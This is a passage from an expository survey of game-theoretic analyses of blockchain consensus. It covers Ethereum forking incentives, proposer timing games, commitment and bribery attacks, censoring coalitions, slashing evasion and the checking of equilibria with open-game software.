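Messages arrive instantly, all validators have equal stakes, and blocks have unlimited space. Nobody can refuse to propose or vote. But the game starts just after a period of network trouble, so the tree may already contain forks and blocks with few votes.

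Pavloff and colleagues compare two strategies, obedient and cunning. Obedient players follow the fork-choice rule. A cunning proposer picks the oldest parent from which the new block, with its boost, will still become the head of the chain. A cunning voter works out which parent a cunning proposer would choose in the next slot if the rest of the committee were obedient, and votes for that block.

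Write ρ for the boost as a fraction of the committee, w_f for the votes on the branch that the rule selects and w_g for those on a rival branch. The two proposer strategies differ only when

w_f − w_g ≤ ρa

which the paper calls the cunning condition. The rival branch can be empty, in which case w_g is zero and the proposer simply starts a new branch beside a weak block.

Suppose each committee has 100 voters, the boost is worth 40 votes, and x is 1. Block P has all 100 votes from its slot. The next block, Q, arrived late, so only 30 voters in its slot chose it and the other 70 voted for P. Users paid fees of 10 in each slot. Under the fork-choice rule, the next proposer should build on Q, but a new block beside Q would have a boost worth 40 votes against Q's 30 votes.

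| Next proposer's income | Builds on Q | Builds on P |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | 10 | 20 |
| Reward for votes from Q's slot | 81.9 | 92.2 |
| Reward for votes from P's slot | already in Q | 74.1 |
| Proposer's seventh of the vote rewards | 11.7 | 23.8 |
| Total | 21.7 | 33.8 |

The 100 obedient voters in the new slot then vote for the new block, which leads Q by 100 to 30. No later proposer can reverse that lead with a boost of 40. The forker gains about 12, and Q's proposer loses a block worth about 24. The voters in P's slot also lose about a quarter of their pay, because their votes now enter the chain one slot late.

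Ethereum allows something similar through a change called honest reorgs, which lets proposers use their boost to replace a block that has less than 20% of the votes (Rasheed, Desai and Gujar, 2026, *Let Leaders Play Games*). Block Q has 30%, so replacing it would still break the rules.

### Nash from the start, but not after a split vote

If the network has worked perfectly since the first block, everyone obeying the protocol is a Nash equilibrium (Theorem 5). Every block then has a full committee's votes, worth 100, which outweigh the proposer's boost of 40, so a block built anywhere but on the head of the chain is orphaned.

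If the game starts from a tree like the one with P and Q, obedience is not an equilibrium (Proposition 6), because the first proposer does better by forking when everybody else is obedient. All later proposers face a lead of at least 60 votes and follow the rule.

The two results are consistent if the late block is treated as a subgame. In a perfect network, 70 voters could still break the fork-choice rule and vote for P, which would put the next proposer in the same position as in the example. Nobody reaches that position when everyone follows the rule, but it is still part of the game, and following the rule is not an equilibrium there. The rule is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the perfect-network game but not a subgame-perfect one, just like the longest-chain rule in Ewerhart's game. The reason differs, though, because Ewerhart's miners defend blocks they already own, whereas the proposer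 in this example has none and wants the contents of someone else's block.

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Validator Strategies in Ethereum 2.0* (2024) reaches the more favourable conclusion that following the protocol is every validator's best response whatever the others do. This cannot be true with the payoffs of Pavloff and colleagues, because the best vote depends on what others will do. A voter who expects the next proposer to skip a block earns 20x/27 by voting for that block and x by voting for its parent.

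### The fee gap

If the boost ρ is below one half, only one proposer can fork. The rule's branch leads by at most ρa before the fork. The committee's a votes then go to the new branch, which leads by at least a − ρa. The next proposer can reverse this only if a − ρa ≤ ρa, which requires ρ to be at least one half.

With a larger boost, cunning proposers could take turns. Each one builds on the block from two slots earlier, obedient voters follow, and the canonical chain jumps back and forth between two branches. Pavloff and colleagues assume that each block then has an even chance of ending up on the final chain. A proposer who keeps this going expects

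(a/7) · (20x/27) + (f₋₂ + f₋₁)/2

where f₋₁ and f₋₂ are the fees from the last slot and the one before. Only 20x/27 appears because the votes are all late or for the wrong block. Building on the head of the chain earns ax/7 + f₋₁ for certain, since the next committee's votes put that branch out of reach. Forking is therefore at least as good when

(f₋₂ − f₋₁)/2 ≥ ax/27

as Pavloff (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Blockchain's Robustness*, also derives. The right-hand side is what the proposer loses on votes.

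With 100 voters and x equal to 1, forking is worthwhile only if the older slot's fees are at least 7.4 higher than the newer slot's. If the older slot's fees are 20 and the newer slot's are 10, forking is worth 25.6 and obeying is worth 24.3. If the older slot's fees are 16 instead, forking is worth 23.6 and obeying is still worth 24.3.

Ethereum's boost is 0.4, so this condition doesn't apply to it today. A single fork with that boost needs no fee gap, because the forker faces no risk and collects the fees from both slots.

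### Voters who see it coming

Voters lose when proposers take turns. Obedient voters earn 20x/27 each, whereas a voter who votes for the block that the next proposer is expected to build on averages 47x/54, or about 17% more. If all voters are cunning, they can prevent a fork. If the next proposer would be able to return to the old branch, voters expect that and vote for the old branch, so the forker's block gets no votes and the forker earns nothing, which is worse than obeying.

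Pavloff and colleagues conclude that no proposer will deviate if voters are strategic and the boost is at least one half. Their Proposition 8 is more limited, because voters abandon the forker only if the next proposer could reverse the fork. With a boost of 60 votes, if the old branch leads by 30 before the fork, the new branch would lead by 70 after the vote. The next proposer could not overcome that lead, so the fork is profitable. If the old branch leads by 45, the new branch would lead by 55, which the next proposer could overcome, so the fork fails.

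In general, a fork is profitable if the lead is at most ρa and below (1 − ρ)a. The range of profitable leads is therefore widest when the boost ρ is about one half. A boost of 0.6 would give proposers almost exactly the same opportunities to fork as the current 0.4, but only if voters were strategic.

### Why the forking ends

The main result, Theorem 9, is that in every Nash equilibrium there is a slot after which all validators follow the protocol.

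Suppose a proposer builds on the head of the chain. That branch already has at least as many votes as any rival, and the committee adds *a* more votes, so its lead is now at least *a* and no boost smaller than *a* can overcome it. The next proposer therefore has to build on the same branch. The voters know this and vote for it, and the same argument applies to every later slot.

The other possibility is that no proposer ever obeys the protocol. Each proposer disobeys only if the fees two slots back exceed the fees one slot back, so fees would have to fall in every slot, forever. But fees are positive and come in whole units, so they must eventually stop falling, and the next proposer then obeys.

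In the example with 100 voters, the fees must fall by at least 7.4 each time. If they start at 40, at most five proposers in a row can find forking worthwhile. If fees are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability that they fall five times in a row is at most 1 in 720.

The theorem covers only obedient and cunning strategies, so "every Nash equilibrium" means every equilibrium of a game with those two choices. It also assumes that messages arrive instantly after the game begins. On a real network, late blocks still appear, and each one can restart the game. Pavloff and colleagues quote a measurement that 98% of blocks arrive within four seconds. If the other 2% are late, that is about 144 blocks a day, although many of them will still have too many votes to replace. I therefore read the theorem as describing how quickly one disturbance dies out, and a boost of 0.4 limits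 the damage from each one to a single fork.

### Waiting on purpose

Pavloff and colleagues assume that proposers publish at second 0, but blocks can also be late because proposers wait to earn more. Users keep sending transactions, and a proposer can profit from choosing and ordering them, for example by trading on price differences between exchanges. This income, known as maximal extractable value (MEV), grows with every second the proposer waits. A Bitcoin miner who waited would risk losing the block to a competitor, but an Ethereum proposer is the only one who can propose a block in their slot.

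*Time is Money* (Schwarz-Schilling, Saleh and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal account of these timing games. A proposer whose block becomes canonical earns a fixed reward plus μ for each unit of time since the previous canonical block. The block is canonical if enough of its committee votes for it and the next proposer builds on it. A voter earns 1 if their vote agrees with the block's final status and reaches the next proposer in time, and if the next block is canonical. The rewards of both proposers and voters therefore depend on the next slot.

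The game has an equilibrium for every possible release time. If everyone expects blocks at second 3, voters reject any block released at another time, and proposers release at second 3. The same reasoning works for second 0 or second 10. A voter loses nothing by rejecting a late block if the others reject it too, because a vote against a rejected block counts as correct. Players would therefore carry out this punishment, unlike the chain store's price war.

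Proposers earn the same in all of these equilibria, since blocks are always one slot apart. A proposer earns more by waiting longer than the previous one did, but this takes value from the next proposer's block.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that voters know when the proposer released the block. Real voters know only when it reached them, so they cannot tell a deliberate delay from a slow connection. Rasheed and colleagues add that with Ethereum's deadline at second 4, accepting any block that arrives by then is itself an equilibrium for voters. A proposer with a fast connection can wait for most of the four seconds before releasing its block.

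In 2023, Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues found that Ethereum proposers could have profited by waiting but were not doing so deliberately. Most delays came from slow signing. More recent work describes timing games as common, and Rasheed and colleagues put the profitable delay seen in practice at 2.5 to 3 seconds.

Some obvious ways to discourage late blocks have flaws. Passing each block's fees to the next proposer would remove the reason to wait, but also the reason to include any transactions. Fines for missed slots would also fall on honest proposers with bad connections. Relays, the intermediaries through which builders mostly reach proposers, could refuse late blocks, but they might lose business to relays that accept them.

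### A reward that shrinks while the proposer waits

In *Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Babel and Saraf (2025) study blockchains without fixed slots. The next proposer, or leader, can publish as soon as it has received the previous block and votes from a quorum of validators, usually just over two thirds. Rounds are as fast as the network allows, so a leader who waits slows everybody down. Payoffs are long-run income per unit of time.

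Validators who can delay their blocks face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that 100 equal validators take turns at random, a block pays a fixed 0.1 ETH, and MEV adds 0.0065 ETH for each second since the last block, the rate Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues estimated for Ethereum. If rounds take one second, the validators together earn 0.1065 ETH per second. A leader who waits two more seconds gains 0.013 ETH. The delay costs the group about 0.21 ETH, but the leader bears only a hundredth of that, or 0.002 ETH, so the leader waits. If everyone does this, rounds take three seconds and the group's income falls to 0.04 ETH per second.

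Alpturer and colleagues propose a block reward B that falls in a straight line from b₀ at time zero to nothing at the timeout τ, when validators give up on the leader. To measure the time, every validator reports how long the round took on its own clock, and the protocol uses the m-th smallest report. Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions under which prompt proposals and truthful reports form a subgame-perfect Bayes–Nash equilibrium:

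- M(x) + B(x) falls as x rises, where M(x) is the MEV after a round of length x.
- m > n − c, where n is the number of validators and c the size of the quorum.

"Bayes" refers to the fact that nobody knows how long each message took, so players maximise their expected payoff given what they have observed.

The second condition ensures that the measured time includes any deliberate delay by the leader. With 100 validators and a quorum of 67, up to 33 validators may have received the previous block very late, and their clocks can show almost any figure. The 34 smallest reports must therefore include at least one from a member of the quorum. All members of the quorum had the previous block before the leader could publish, so their clocks include all of the leader's delay. If m is at least 34, a leader who waits a second longer adds a second to the measured time and, by the first condition, loses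 more in block reward than they gain in MEV.

If MEV grows at a constant rate μ, the first condition becomes b₀ > μτ. With a 12-second timeout and the Ethereum estimate of μ, b₀ must exceed 0.078 ETH. If b₀ is 0.12 ETH, waiting three seconds gains the leader 0.0195 ETH and costs 0.03 ETH. If b₀ is 0.06 ETH, the same wait costs 0.015 ETH, so the leader waits.

Alpturer and colleagues point out that Ethereum's total reward per block is much more than 0.078 ETH. But that total includes the voters' pay, which is seven times the proposer's share of the vote rewards. The comparison shows that Ethereum could afford such a scheme, perhaps by moving money from voters to proposers.

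Because the payoff is long-run, checking one deviation at a time would prove little, as in inertial mining. The proof still works because publishing at once gives the leader both the highest reward and the shortest round, whatever happened earlier. Subgame perfection is also easier to achieve here than in the mining games, because a quorum settles each block before the next one, so players never have old blocks to defend on a losing branch.

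Validators have a weaker incentive to report truthfully, because a validator's report affects only other leaders' rewards. Telling the truth is a best response only because lying gains nothing. Members of a group could therefore agree to report zero for one another. In the example, where m is 66, a group of up to 33 would do so and still publish at once, because enough honest reports remain to expose a delay.

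A group of 66 or more could hide its delays completely. Alpturer and colleagues prove that many of its members would be better off if everyone were honest, provided that for most validators the measured round averages less than about a seventh of the timeout. They infer that such a group would not last, which I find less convincing than the theorem. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer that everyone be honest, but none gains by being the only honest one. Similarly, a member who was the only one to leave the group would lose the favourable reports while the others went on delaying.

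The scheme also favours validators with fast connections, who already have an advantage. In calculations with Ethereum-like parameters, this widens the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid validators by at most a couple of percentage points.

### Two proposers in one slot

Rasheed and colleagues keep Ethereum's fixed slots but bring back competition with 2-Prop, a design that draws two proposers for each slot. Committee members may vote for both blocks if both arrive by second 4, and they report which came first. A block needs votes from just over two thirds of the committee. If both blocks reach that number, a random draw confirms one.

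The two proposers then split the income of whichever block is confirmed, in proportion to the number of voters who received each proposer's block first. If only one block gets enough votes, its proposer gets all the income.

Sharing removes most of the gain from waiting. Rasheed and colleagues measured about 30,000 Ethereum blocks and found that a block's value grows by about 3% for each second of delay. A proposer without a rival who waits one second gains the full 3%. In 2-Prop, the draw picks the delayed block only half the time, so waiting raises the expected shared income by 1.5%. Two equal proposers who publish immediately get half each. If one waits a second, it must still reach at least 49.3% of the voters first to break even, and the delay is likely to lose it far more than 0.7 percentage points of the voters.

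By Theorem 1, publishing at once is a Nash equilibrium for two proposers with equally fast connections if the block's value at most doubles during the four seconds and delivery times are reasonably concentrated and no longer than four seconds. At 3% per second, the value grows by 12%, well within the limit. Rasheed and colleagues solved 75 games numerically for unequal connections. In these games, the slower proposer never waits, and the faster one waits only if the rival's block takes about four seconds on average to reach a voter, in which case the rival hardly competes.

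| | Shrinking reward | Two proposers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of blocks | As fast as the network allows | Fixed slots |
| What voters report | Length of the round | Which block arrived first |
| What a late proposer loses | Part of the block reward | Part of the shared income |
| Equilibrium proved | Subgame-perfect Bayes–Nash | Nash, for equal connections |
| Main weakness | Reward too small, or a large group of false reporters | Very slow rival, or both proposers in one group |

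The difference in equilibrium concept matters little because the two proposers move once and simultaneously, and their game has no later subgame in which either would want to abandon its plan. In practice, a shrinking reward has to exceed all the MEV that could build up before the timeout, whereas 2-Prop divides existing income but discards one block in most slots.

One operator could still control both proposers. An operator with 30% of the stake has a 30% chance of being the only proposer in an ordinary slot and a 9% chance of being both proposers in 2-Prop. Rasheed and colleagues also assume that voters report the order truthfully. But voters earn nothing extra for an honest report, as with the shrinking reward. A voter who shares an owner with a proposer therefore has a reason to lie, and even a small payment from outside the protocol could persuade the others to do the same.

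## Outside payments, commitments and penalties that come too late

If a player can commit to an otherwise empty threat before the others move, the threat becomes credible, and backward induction may then lead everyone to break the protocol.

### Making a threat binding

The chain store could not deter the local business because, after entry, fighting earned 0 and sharing earned 2. Suppose the chain first gives a deposit of 3 to a third party, who keeps it only if the chain shares the market with an entrant. Fighting is now the chain's best choice after entry, so the business stays out, and the chain earns 5 and gets its deposit back.

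On Ethereum, a player can commit to a strategy without a trusted third party by using a smart contract, a program that the blockchain stores and runs. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) represents such a contract as an extra move in the game tree that removes some of the player's own later options. Having this move is equivalent to being the leader in a Stackelberg game, where one player commits to a strategy and the others respond. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) lets players commit in turn, so that one commitment can depend on another, and shows that this can create equilibria that the original game lacks.

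### A proposer who threatens to leave out votes

Ethereum's voters earn their full reward only if the next block includes their vote, which gives the next proposer power over them. Sarenche, Tas and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism*, study a proposer who uses this power to replace the block before its own. Let P be the last block on the chain and Q the block that is about to follow it. The moves come in this order:

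1. The proposer due after Q asks Q's committee to vote for P, and commits to leaving all other votes out of its own block.
2. Q's proposer publishes Q.
3. The committee members vote simultaneously.
4. The committed proposer builds on P if fewer than 40% of the committee voted for Q, because the proposer boost then outweighs those votes. Otherwise it builds on Q.

Let r be the part of a vote's pay that depends on naming the right block in time, about a quarter of the total. A single voter earns:

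| | Fewer than 40% vote for Q | 40% or more vote for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Voter chooses P | r | 0 |
| Voter chooses Q | 0 | 0 |

If the attack works, a vote for P is correct and on time. If it fails, a vote for P is wrong, but a vote for Q does no better because the proposer leaves it out. Choosing P is therefore never worse and sometimes better, which makes it a weakly dominant strategy. Everyone choosing P is a Nash equilibrium.

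Everyone refusing (Q) is also a Nash equilibrium, since a single voter cannot change whether the attack succeeds and earns 0 either way. A proposer who expects another slot later can remove this equilibrium by also threatening to leave anyone who refuses out of that later block. Each voter has a 1 in 32 chance of voting in the slot just before that block, so complying now earns an expected r + r/32 if the attack works and r/32 if it fails, while refusing earns 0 in both cases. Complying is therefore strictly better whatever the others do, even though the extra r/32 is less than 1% of the usual pay for one vote.

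### One threat carried back through several slots

The proposer can also try to replace several blocks at once, and here the game has subgames. Suppose the target is the last two blocks, and two more slots will pass before the committed proposer's own. The proposer asks everyone in slots 1 and 2 to build a rival branch of empty blocks. It commits only to leaving out the votes from slot 2 that don't comply. Backward induction then gives:

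- Voters in slot 2 support only a compliant block, because the committed proposer will leave out any other vote.
- The proposer of slot 2 needs those votes to stay on the chain, so it makes a compliant block, which includes only compliant votes from slot 1.
- Voters in slot 1 therefore comply too.
- The proposer of slot 1 needs their votes and also complies.

In the chain-store game, backward induction rules out the threat in every town, but here the threat is binding, so backward induction extends its effect to the first slot. Sarenche and colleagues prove that it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for everyone to comply, although following the protocol is best if nobody makes the threat.

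The paper also notes that many other subgame-perfect equilibria exist in which the attack fails. If more than half of each committee supports the ordinary chain, no individual voter can gain by complying. The theorem therefore shows only that the attack can succeed. Predicting that it will requires a further argument, such as that voters avoid weakly dominated strategies. A pool with more than 40% of each committee could defeat the attack alone, but the largest pool had 27.8% of the stake in October 2024.

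Without the commitment, the argument fails at the last step. Proposers earn a reward for each vote they include, so the final proposer would include them all, and voters would know this. The proposer needs a deposit that is larger than the rewards it would give up and that it loses if it breaks its commitment. Sarenche and colleagues estimate that replacing one block raises a proposer's average income by about 0.071 ETH, or 56%, and that a failed attempt costs at most about 0.045 ETH in lost vote rewards. On those figures, the threat is profitable on average if it succeeds more than about 39% of the time.

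### Taking the decision away from one proposer

Sarenche and colleagues propose a remedy called DAG votes, in which the next slot's committee decides whether a vote was on time. Its members sign the votes they have seen, and a vote counts as timely once more than half of them have signed it. Any later proposer can put these signatures on the chain, so a single proposer can no longer withhold the reward.

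Following the protocol is then provably a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even with one hostile proposer. If later players follow the protocol, the block at the head of the chain stays there. A vote for that block earns r and any other vote earns nothing, so a proposer who builds elsewhere gets no votes.

The proof requires more than half of each committee to be independent voters, and it leaves out the proposer boost. With the current boost, the requirement rises to more than 70%. If the largest pool acts as one player, the rest of the stake comes to 72.2%, which leaves almost no room for a second pool to do the same. The proof also assumes that committee members sign exactly the votes they saw in time, without showing that this is in their interest.

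### Paying miners to leave something out

Outsiders can also pay miners to keep a transaction off the chain. Suppose somebody offers a high fee for a rival transaction that becomes valid only if the unwanted one is still missing at a deadline. Let f be the fees in an ordinary block, f₁ the fees in a block with the unwanted transaction, and f₂ the fees in the block that collects the bribe. A miner with power λ who finds a block now can earn f₁ − f extra by including the unwanted transaction. By leaving it out, the miner keeps a chance λ of earning f₂ − f extra at the deadline. Leaving it out is better if

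f₂ − f > (f₁ − f)/λ

The smallest miner gains the least from waiting, so it determines how large the bribe must be. If that miner has 0.01% of the mining power and f₁ − f is 0.0001 bitcoins, the bribe has to be more than 1 bitcoin.

*Bribe & Fork* (Avarikioti, Kędzior and colleagues, 2024) shows how a binding threat lowers the bribe needed to keep a transaction off the chain. The largest miner puts down a deposit that it recovers only if the transaction stays off the chain, which gives it a reason to fork away any block containing the transaction. The other miners leave the transaction out to avoid losing their blocks, so the bribe has to persuade only the largest miner. For a miner with 20% of the mining power and an average transaction fee of 0.0001 bitcoins, the paper's approximate formula gives a bribe of 0.002 bitcoins, 500 times less. The deposit is about a fifth of a block reward.

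### Joining a majority that censors the rest

Yeo and Zhang study an attack that needs no payment. One participant publicly invites the others to form a coalition. The others simultaneously choose whether to join, and those who join declare their power. A contract admits them in random order until the total declared power reaches a threshold t of at least one half. The members then ignore everyone else's blocks, and a member with power v earns v/V of the rewards, where V is the coalition's true total power.

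Posting the invitation, joining and declaring one's true power form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof checks each alternative:

- A participant who stays out earns nothing. No participant has more than 1 − t of the power, so the others reach the threshold anyway.
- Declaring too little doesn't improve a participant's place in the random order, and it may let in extra members who dilute the rewards.
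- Declaring too much may close the coalition before it has enough real power, and the attack then fails.
- The participant who posts the invitation is sure of a place and earns v/V, which is more than v.

Suppose ten participants have 10% of the power each and the threshold is 60%. The initiator's share rises from 10% to 16.7%. Each of the other nine gets one of the five remaining places with probability 5/9, so their expected share is 9.3%, less than the 10% they would earn with no attack. They join because they would earn nothing by staying out once everybody else joins. Yeo and Zhang compare this to a tragedy of the commons.

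In the same example, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to join after the invitation, because the initiator and one responder would together have only 20%. The outcome therefore depends on what the players expect each other to do, as in the coordination game of Biais and colleagues.

The coalition also needs information that is hard to get. Members must know the coalition's true total power, and a few false declarations could make the others distrust the whole scheme. Yeo and Zhang assume that detection would reduce the currency's value by more than the attack earns, so members must also know how many participants they can exclude before outsiders notice.

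Like selfish mining, the attack depends on share payoffs. Yeo and Zhang assume that every time step adds a block to the chain, so the excluded participants' rewards go to the members. If payoffs were block counts and the number of finds were fixed, censoring would gain the members nothing.

One countermeasure is to make the block reward grow with the number of participants. In the example, a block with six participants would have to pay less than 60% of what a block with ten pays. But a coalition that controls the chain could refuse to apply the new rule.

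### Penalties that the offenders can block

Many proof-of-stake systems confiscate the stake of validators who sign two conflicting blocks, a penalty known as slashing. The usual argument for slashing is that a validator looking for accomplices would have to commit the offence to find out whether others will join.

In *Too Late to Slash*, Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) argue that validators can find out whether enough others will join an attack without committing a punishable offence. In their game, validators first sign a statement of interest, which is not punishable, and they finalise two conflicting blocks only if enough of them sign. The penalty is a transaction that takes effect only if a finalised block includes it. A coalition above what the paper calls the monopoly threshold can finalise conflicting blocks and decide which transactions go into them, so it keeps the penalties out until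 its members have withdrawn their stakes.

A validator gains ε if the attack succeeds and loses the stake s if a penalty takes effect or if the withdrawal is incomplete when the game ends. Joining is an ex post Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is a best reply however many validators turn out to be willing. If the number of willing validators is below the threshold, everybody earns 0 and no validator can cause an attack by deviating alone. Above the threshold, each willing validator earns ε, the highest payoff in the game. The result holds for any positive ε, however large the stake.

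That last claim depends on the attack being almost certain to work. If it fails with probability η, Chung and Liu-Zhang show that joining remains better than honesty when

ε > (ε + s)η

For a gain of 0.01 ETH and a stake of 32 ETH, η must be below about 0.03%. Validators may reasonably fear a larger risk, because users could agree outside the protocol to confiscate their stakes and the currency's price could collapse. The model leaves out both possibilities, and Chung and Liu-Zhang accept that outside enforcement may be the only effective response.

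The theorem is a Nash result, so it does not show that members would keep to the plan after one of them deviated. If the protocol pays informers, members have a reason to report each other. To offset it, each member must put down a deposit at least as large as all the rewards they could collect by reporting the others. With 1,000 validators and a reward of 0.1 ETH for reporting each one, that is 99.9 ETH per member. Rewards for informers make this attack harder to organise, whereas a larger stake does not if the coalition is sure to escape the penalty.

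### Held-back rewards as a deposit

Proof-of-work miners have no stake to confiscate. *Delayed Blockchain Protocols* (Stone, 2018) proposes freezing each block reward for k steps and cancelling a miner's frozen rewards if anyone proves the miner double spent. Bitcoin already freezes rewards for a hundred blocks, but it doesn't use the delay to punish miners.

Stone starts with a repeated game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If everybody chooses 0, each earns a. If exactly two choose 1, those two earn b each and the others earn nothing. Any other combination pays nobody. After a pair deviates, the others choose 1 for t rounds, so nobody earns anything. A player who discounts each later round by δ does not gain from joining such a pair if

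1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵗ ≥ b/a

The left side is what cooperation is worth during the round of the deviation and the t rounds of punishment, measured in units of a. When b is twice a, the minimum discount factor is:

| Rounds of punishment | Lowest δ that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 |

A single round of punishment deters only players who do not discount future payoffs at all. In a game with many players, nobody can earn anything by switching to 0 while the rest choose 1, so the punishment is credible.

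In the mining version, the double spend has to earn more than the frozen rewards that the miner would lose. Stone discounts those rewards back to the start of the game but counts the double spend at full value, so the deposit appears to shrink the longer the game has run. Valued at the moment of the attack instead, the deposit of a miner with power p is worth

pR(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)

where R is the block reward. For a patient miner with 30% of the power and a delay of 100 blocks, this is about 30 rewards. In the finite game without a deposit, such a miner could profit from double spending a payment of only 2⅓ rewards. Lengthening the delay raises the deposit, but never above pRδ/(1 − δ), and it makes honest miners wait longer too. Stone leaves the exact conditions for subgame perfection to future work.

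The deposit only works if somebody gets the proof onto the chain before the rewards unfreeze. If the miner has 30% of the power, the others are practically certain to find at least one of the next hundred blocks, where they can include the proof. But a majority miner who builds only on their own blocks can leave the proof out until the rewards unfreeze, as Chung and Liu-Zhang's coalition does with penalties.

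### A victim who would fight back

A victim who can rent mining power can punish a double spend without help from the protocol. Renting a majority is cheap because the attacker collects the block rewards on the new branch. In *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, Daniel Moroz and three co-authors put the net cost of replacing e blocks at (κ + Δ)e block rewards, where κ is the extra cost of renting so many machines at once and Δ is the fall in the currency's price. If both are 5%, replacing six blocks costs 0.6 block rewards.

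In the Retaliation game, the attacker and the victim take turns to fight or quit. Fighting costs a player c and takes back the disputed payment, whose value falls with every attack. A victim who quits also loses r in reputation, while an anonymous attacker loses nothing by quitting.

Suppose the payment is worth $10,000 and loses $1,000 with each attack, a fight costs $7,500, and the victim's reputation is worth $1,500. Ignoring what each side has already spent, the choices are:

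| Turn | Player | Fights, and the other side quits | Quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker | 2,500 | 0 |
| 2 | Victim | 1,500 | −1,500 |
| 3 | Attacker | 500 | 0 |
| 4 | Victim | −500 | −1,500 |
| 5 | Attacker | −1,500 | 0 |

The attacker would quit at turn 5, so the victim fights at turn 4, because losing $500 is better than losing $1,500. Fighting at turn 3 would therefore cost the attacker $7,500 and gain nothing, so the attacker quits then. The victim can then safely fight at turn 2, so the attacker does not start. Without the reputation loss, the victim would quit at turn 4, and the same reasoning would lead the attacker to start.

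No attack is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the victim has the last profitable move. When the payment loses a fixed fraction γ of its original value v each time, r > γv is sufficient. Here, γv is $1,000.

The model's assumptions may not hold. It needs either a falling price or rising costs, but Moroz and co-authors report that Bitcoin Gold's price rose after an attack in January 2020. An attacker who robs several victims at once may also have more at stake than any one of them. In February 2020, Moroz and co-authors found what looked like counterattacks on Bitcoin Gold, including one exchange of four moves. If both sides had known the costs and played the model's equilibrium, nobody would have attacked, so at least one side was probably wrong about the other.

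### Who has to commit

| Case | Who must commit beforehand | What makes the plan believable | What the authors prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out votes | The next proposer | A deposit larger than the lost vote rewards | Subgame-perfect equilibrium with an attack |
| Censoring majority | Nobody | Members would orphan a block built on an outsider's | Subgame-perfect equilibrium with an attack |
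| Blocking penalties | Nobody, unless informers earn rewards | Control over which transactions enter the chain | Ex post Nash equilibrium with an attack |
| Frozen rewards | The protocol's designers | Coins that the miner cannot yet spend | A condition for deterrence |
| Counterattack | Nobody | The victim's reputation | Subgame-perfect equilibrium without an attack |

Sarenche and colleagues let only the proposer commit, and leave open what happens when everyone can. The order of commitments would then matter. If 40% of a committee committed to voting for Q before the next proposer made any threat, a threat could not succeed. Carrying one out would only lose the proposer the rewards for the votes it left out, so it would make no threat, and the voters would receive their full pay.

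## Checking equilibria by splitting the game into parts

Sarenche and colleagues traced a binding threat back through two slots by hand, but doing so is impractical in a longer game. In a mining game with three miners, whoever finds block t can choose among t parents, so T stages allow 3ᵀ · T! possible sequences of play, or 162 for three stages and about 214 billion for ten. Researchers therefore use software, and some split the game into parts and check each separately. This is difficult when rewards are settled at the end, because a part from the middle of the game contains decisions but not their payoffs.

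### One episode of a staking game

In 2022 the CyberCat Institute, a research group that writes software for game theory, published a simplified model of Ethereum's proof of stake. Each episode starts with a tree of blocks and the votes they have received. A proposer either adds a block to any existing block or waits. Two validators then each vote for the block they think is the end of the chain. A player earns 2 if, in the next episode, their choice lies on the path to the heaviest chain.

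Payments made during an episode go to the players who moved in the previous episode. In the code, a validator's decision returns a payoff of 0, with a note that the real payoff comes later.

The model handles this with open games, which Ghani, Hedges and colleagues introduced in *Compositional Game Theory* (2016). An open game is a part of a game with a gap at each end. To test a strategy, the modeller fills both gaps. A state x describes what has happened so far, and a continuation k is a rule that gives the payoff for each way the part could end. A strategy σ chooses a move σ(x) in state x, and it is a best reply if

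k(σ(x)) ≥ k(y)

for every available move y. In the staking model, x consists of the tree, the block that was the head two episodes earlier, and the previous validators' votes. The continuation is a function that works out what each choice will earn in the next episode.

The software, called the Open Game Engine, reports more than whether a check passed. According to CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), it also lists the move played, its payoff, the best available move and that move's payoff, so a failed check shows who would deviate and how.

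### Joining two parts

When one part follows another, the later part supplies the continuation for the earlier one. Suppose the later players follow the strategies τ, and write P(τ, y) for the result they reach if the earlier part ends in y. If payoffs pass back unchanged, the earlier players face

k′(y) = k(P(τ, y))

In the chain-store game, if the chain store plans to fight, the local business gets k′(enter) = 0 and k′(stay out) = 1, so it stays out. Ghani and colleagues check the later part of the game only at the position the earlier players reach. Since nobody enters, the check never covers the plan to fight, and the empty threat passes the check. This is correct for Nash equilibrium, which is what they set out to capture.

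In *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games*, Ghani, Kupke and colleagues (2017) test the later part of a game at every position the earlier part could lead to. The plan to fight therefore fails this test at the position after entry, as subgame perfection requires.

The difference also matters when one player moves more than once. The 2016 rule tests each decision with all other decisions held fixed, including the same player's later ones, and its theorem about sequential games assumes a different player at every stage. In the three-stage mining game, a rival's first block contains a miner's payment. If the miner forks at stage 2 and returns to the longest-chain rule at stage 3, it only loses a block, so the longest-chain rule passes the 2016 test at stage 2. It also passes at stage 3, because the test there covers only the single chain that the longest-chain rule produces. But if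 the payment is large enough, the miner gains by forking and then extending the fork, so the longest-chain rule is not a Nash equilibrium even though it passes the test. Testing the position after the fork would show that the miner gains by extending it.

The 2017 construction also covers infinitely long games and lets the modeller choose how to combine payoffs across rounds. A strategy passes its test if, after every history, the current move is best given the plan for later rounds. This test is too weak when payoffs are long-run shares, for the same reason the one-shot deviation principle fails there. The longest-chain rule would pass even for a majority miner, who does better by deviating from the rule. The construction has no chance moves, but adding them would not solve this.

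Other work fills some of the gaps. *Bayesian open games* (2019) covers chance and private information, and the engine uses that version for most serious models. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) extends open games to approximate equilibria. Models with accidental forks need this extension.

### A late block and two validators

In the CyberCat Institute's main test, the episode starts from a single chain. The proposer builds on the chain's last block, both validators vote for the new block, and nobody gains by deviating.

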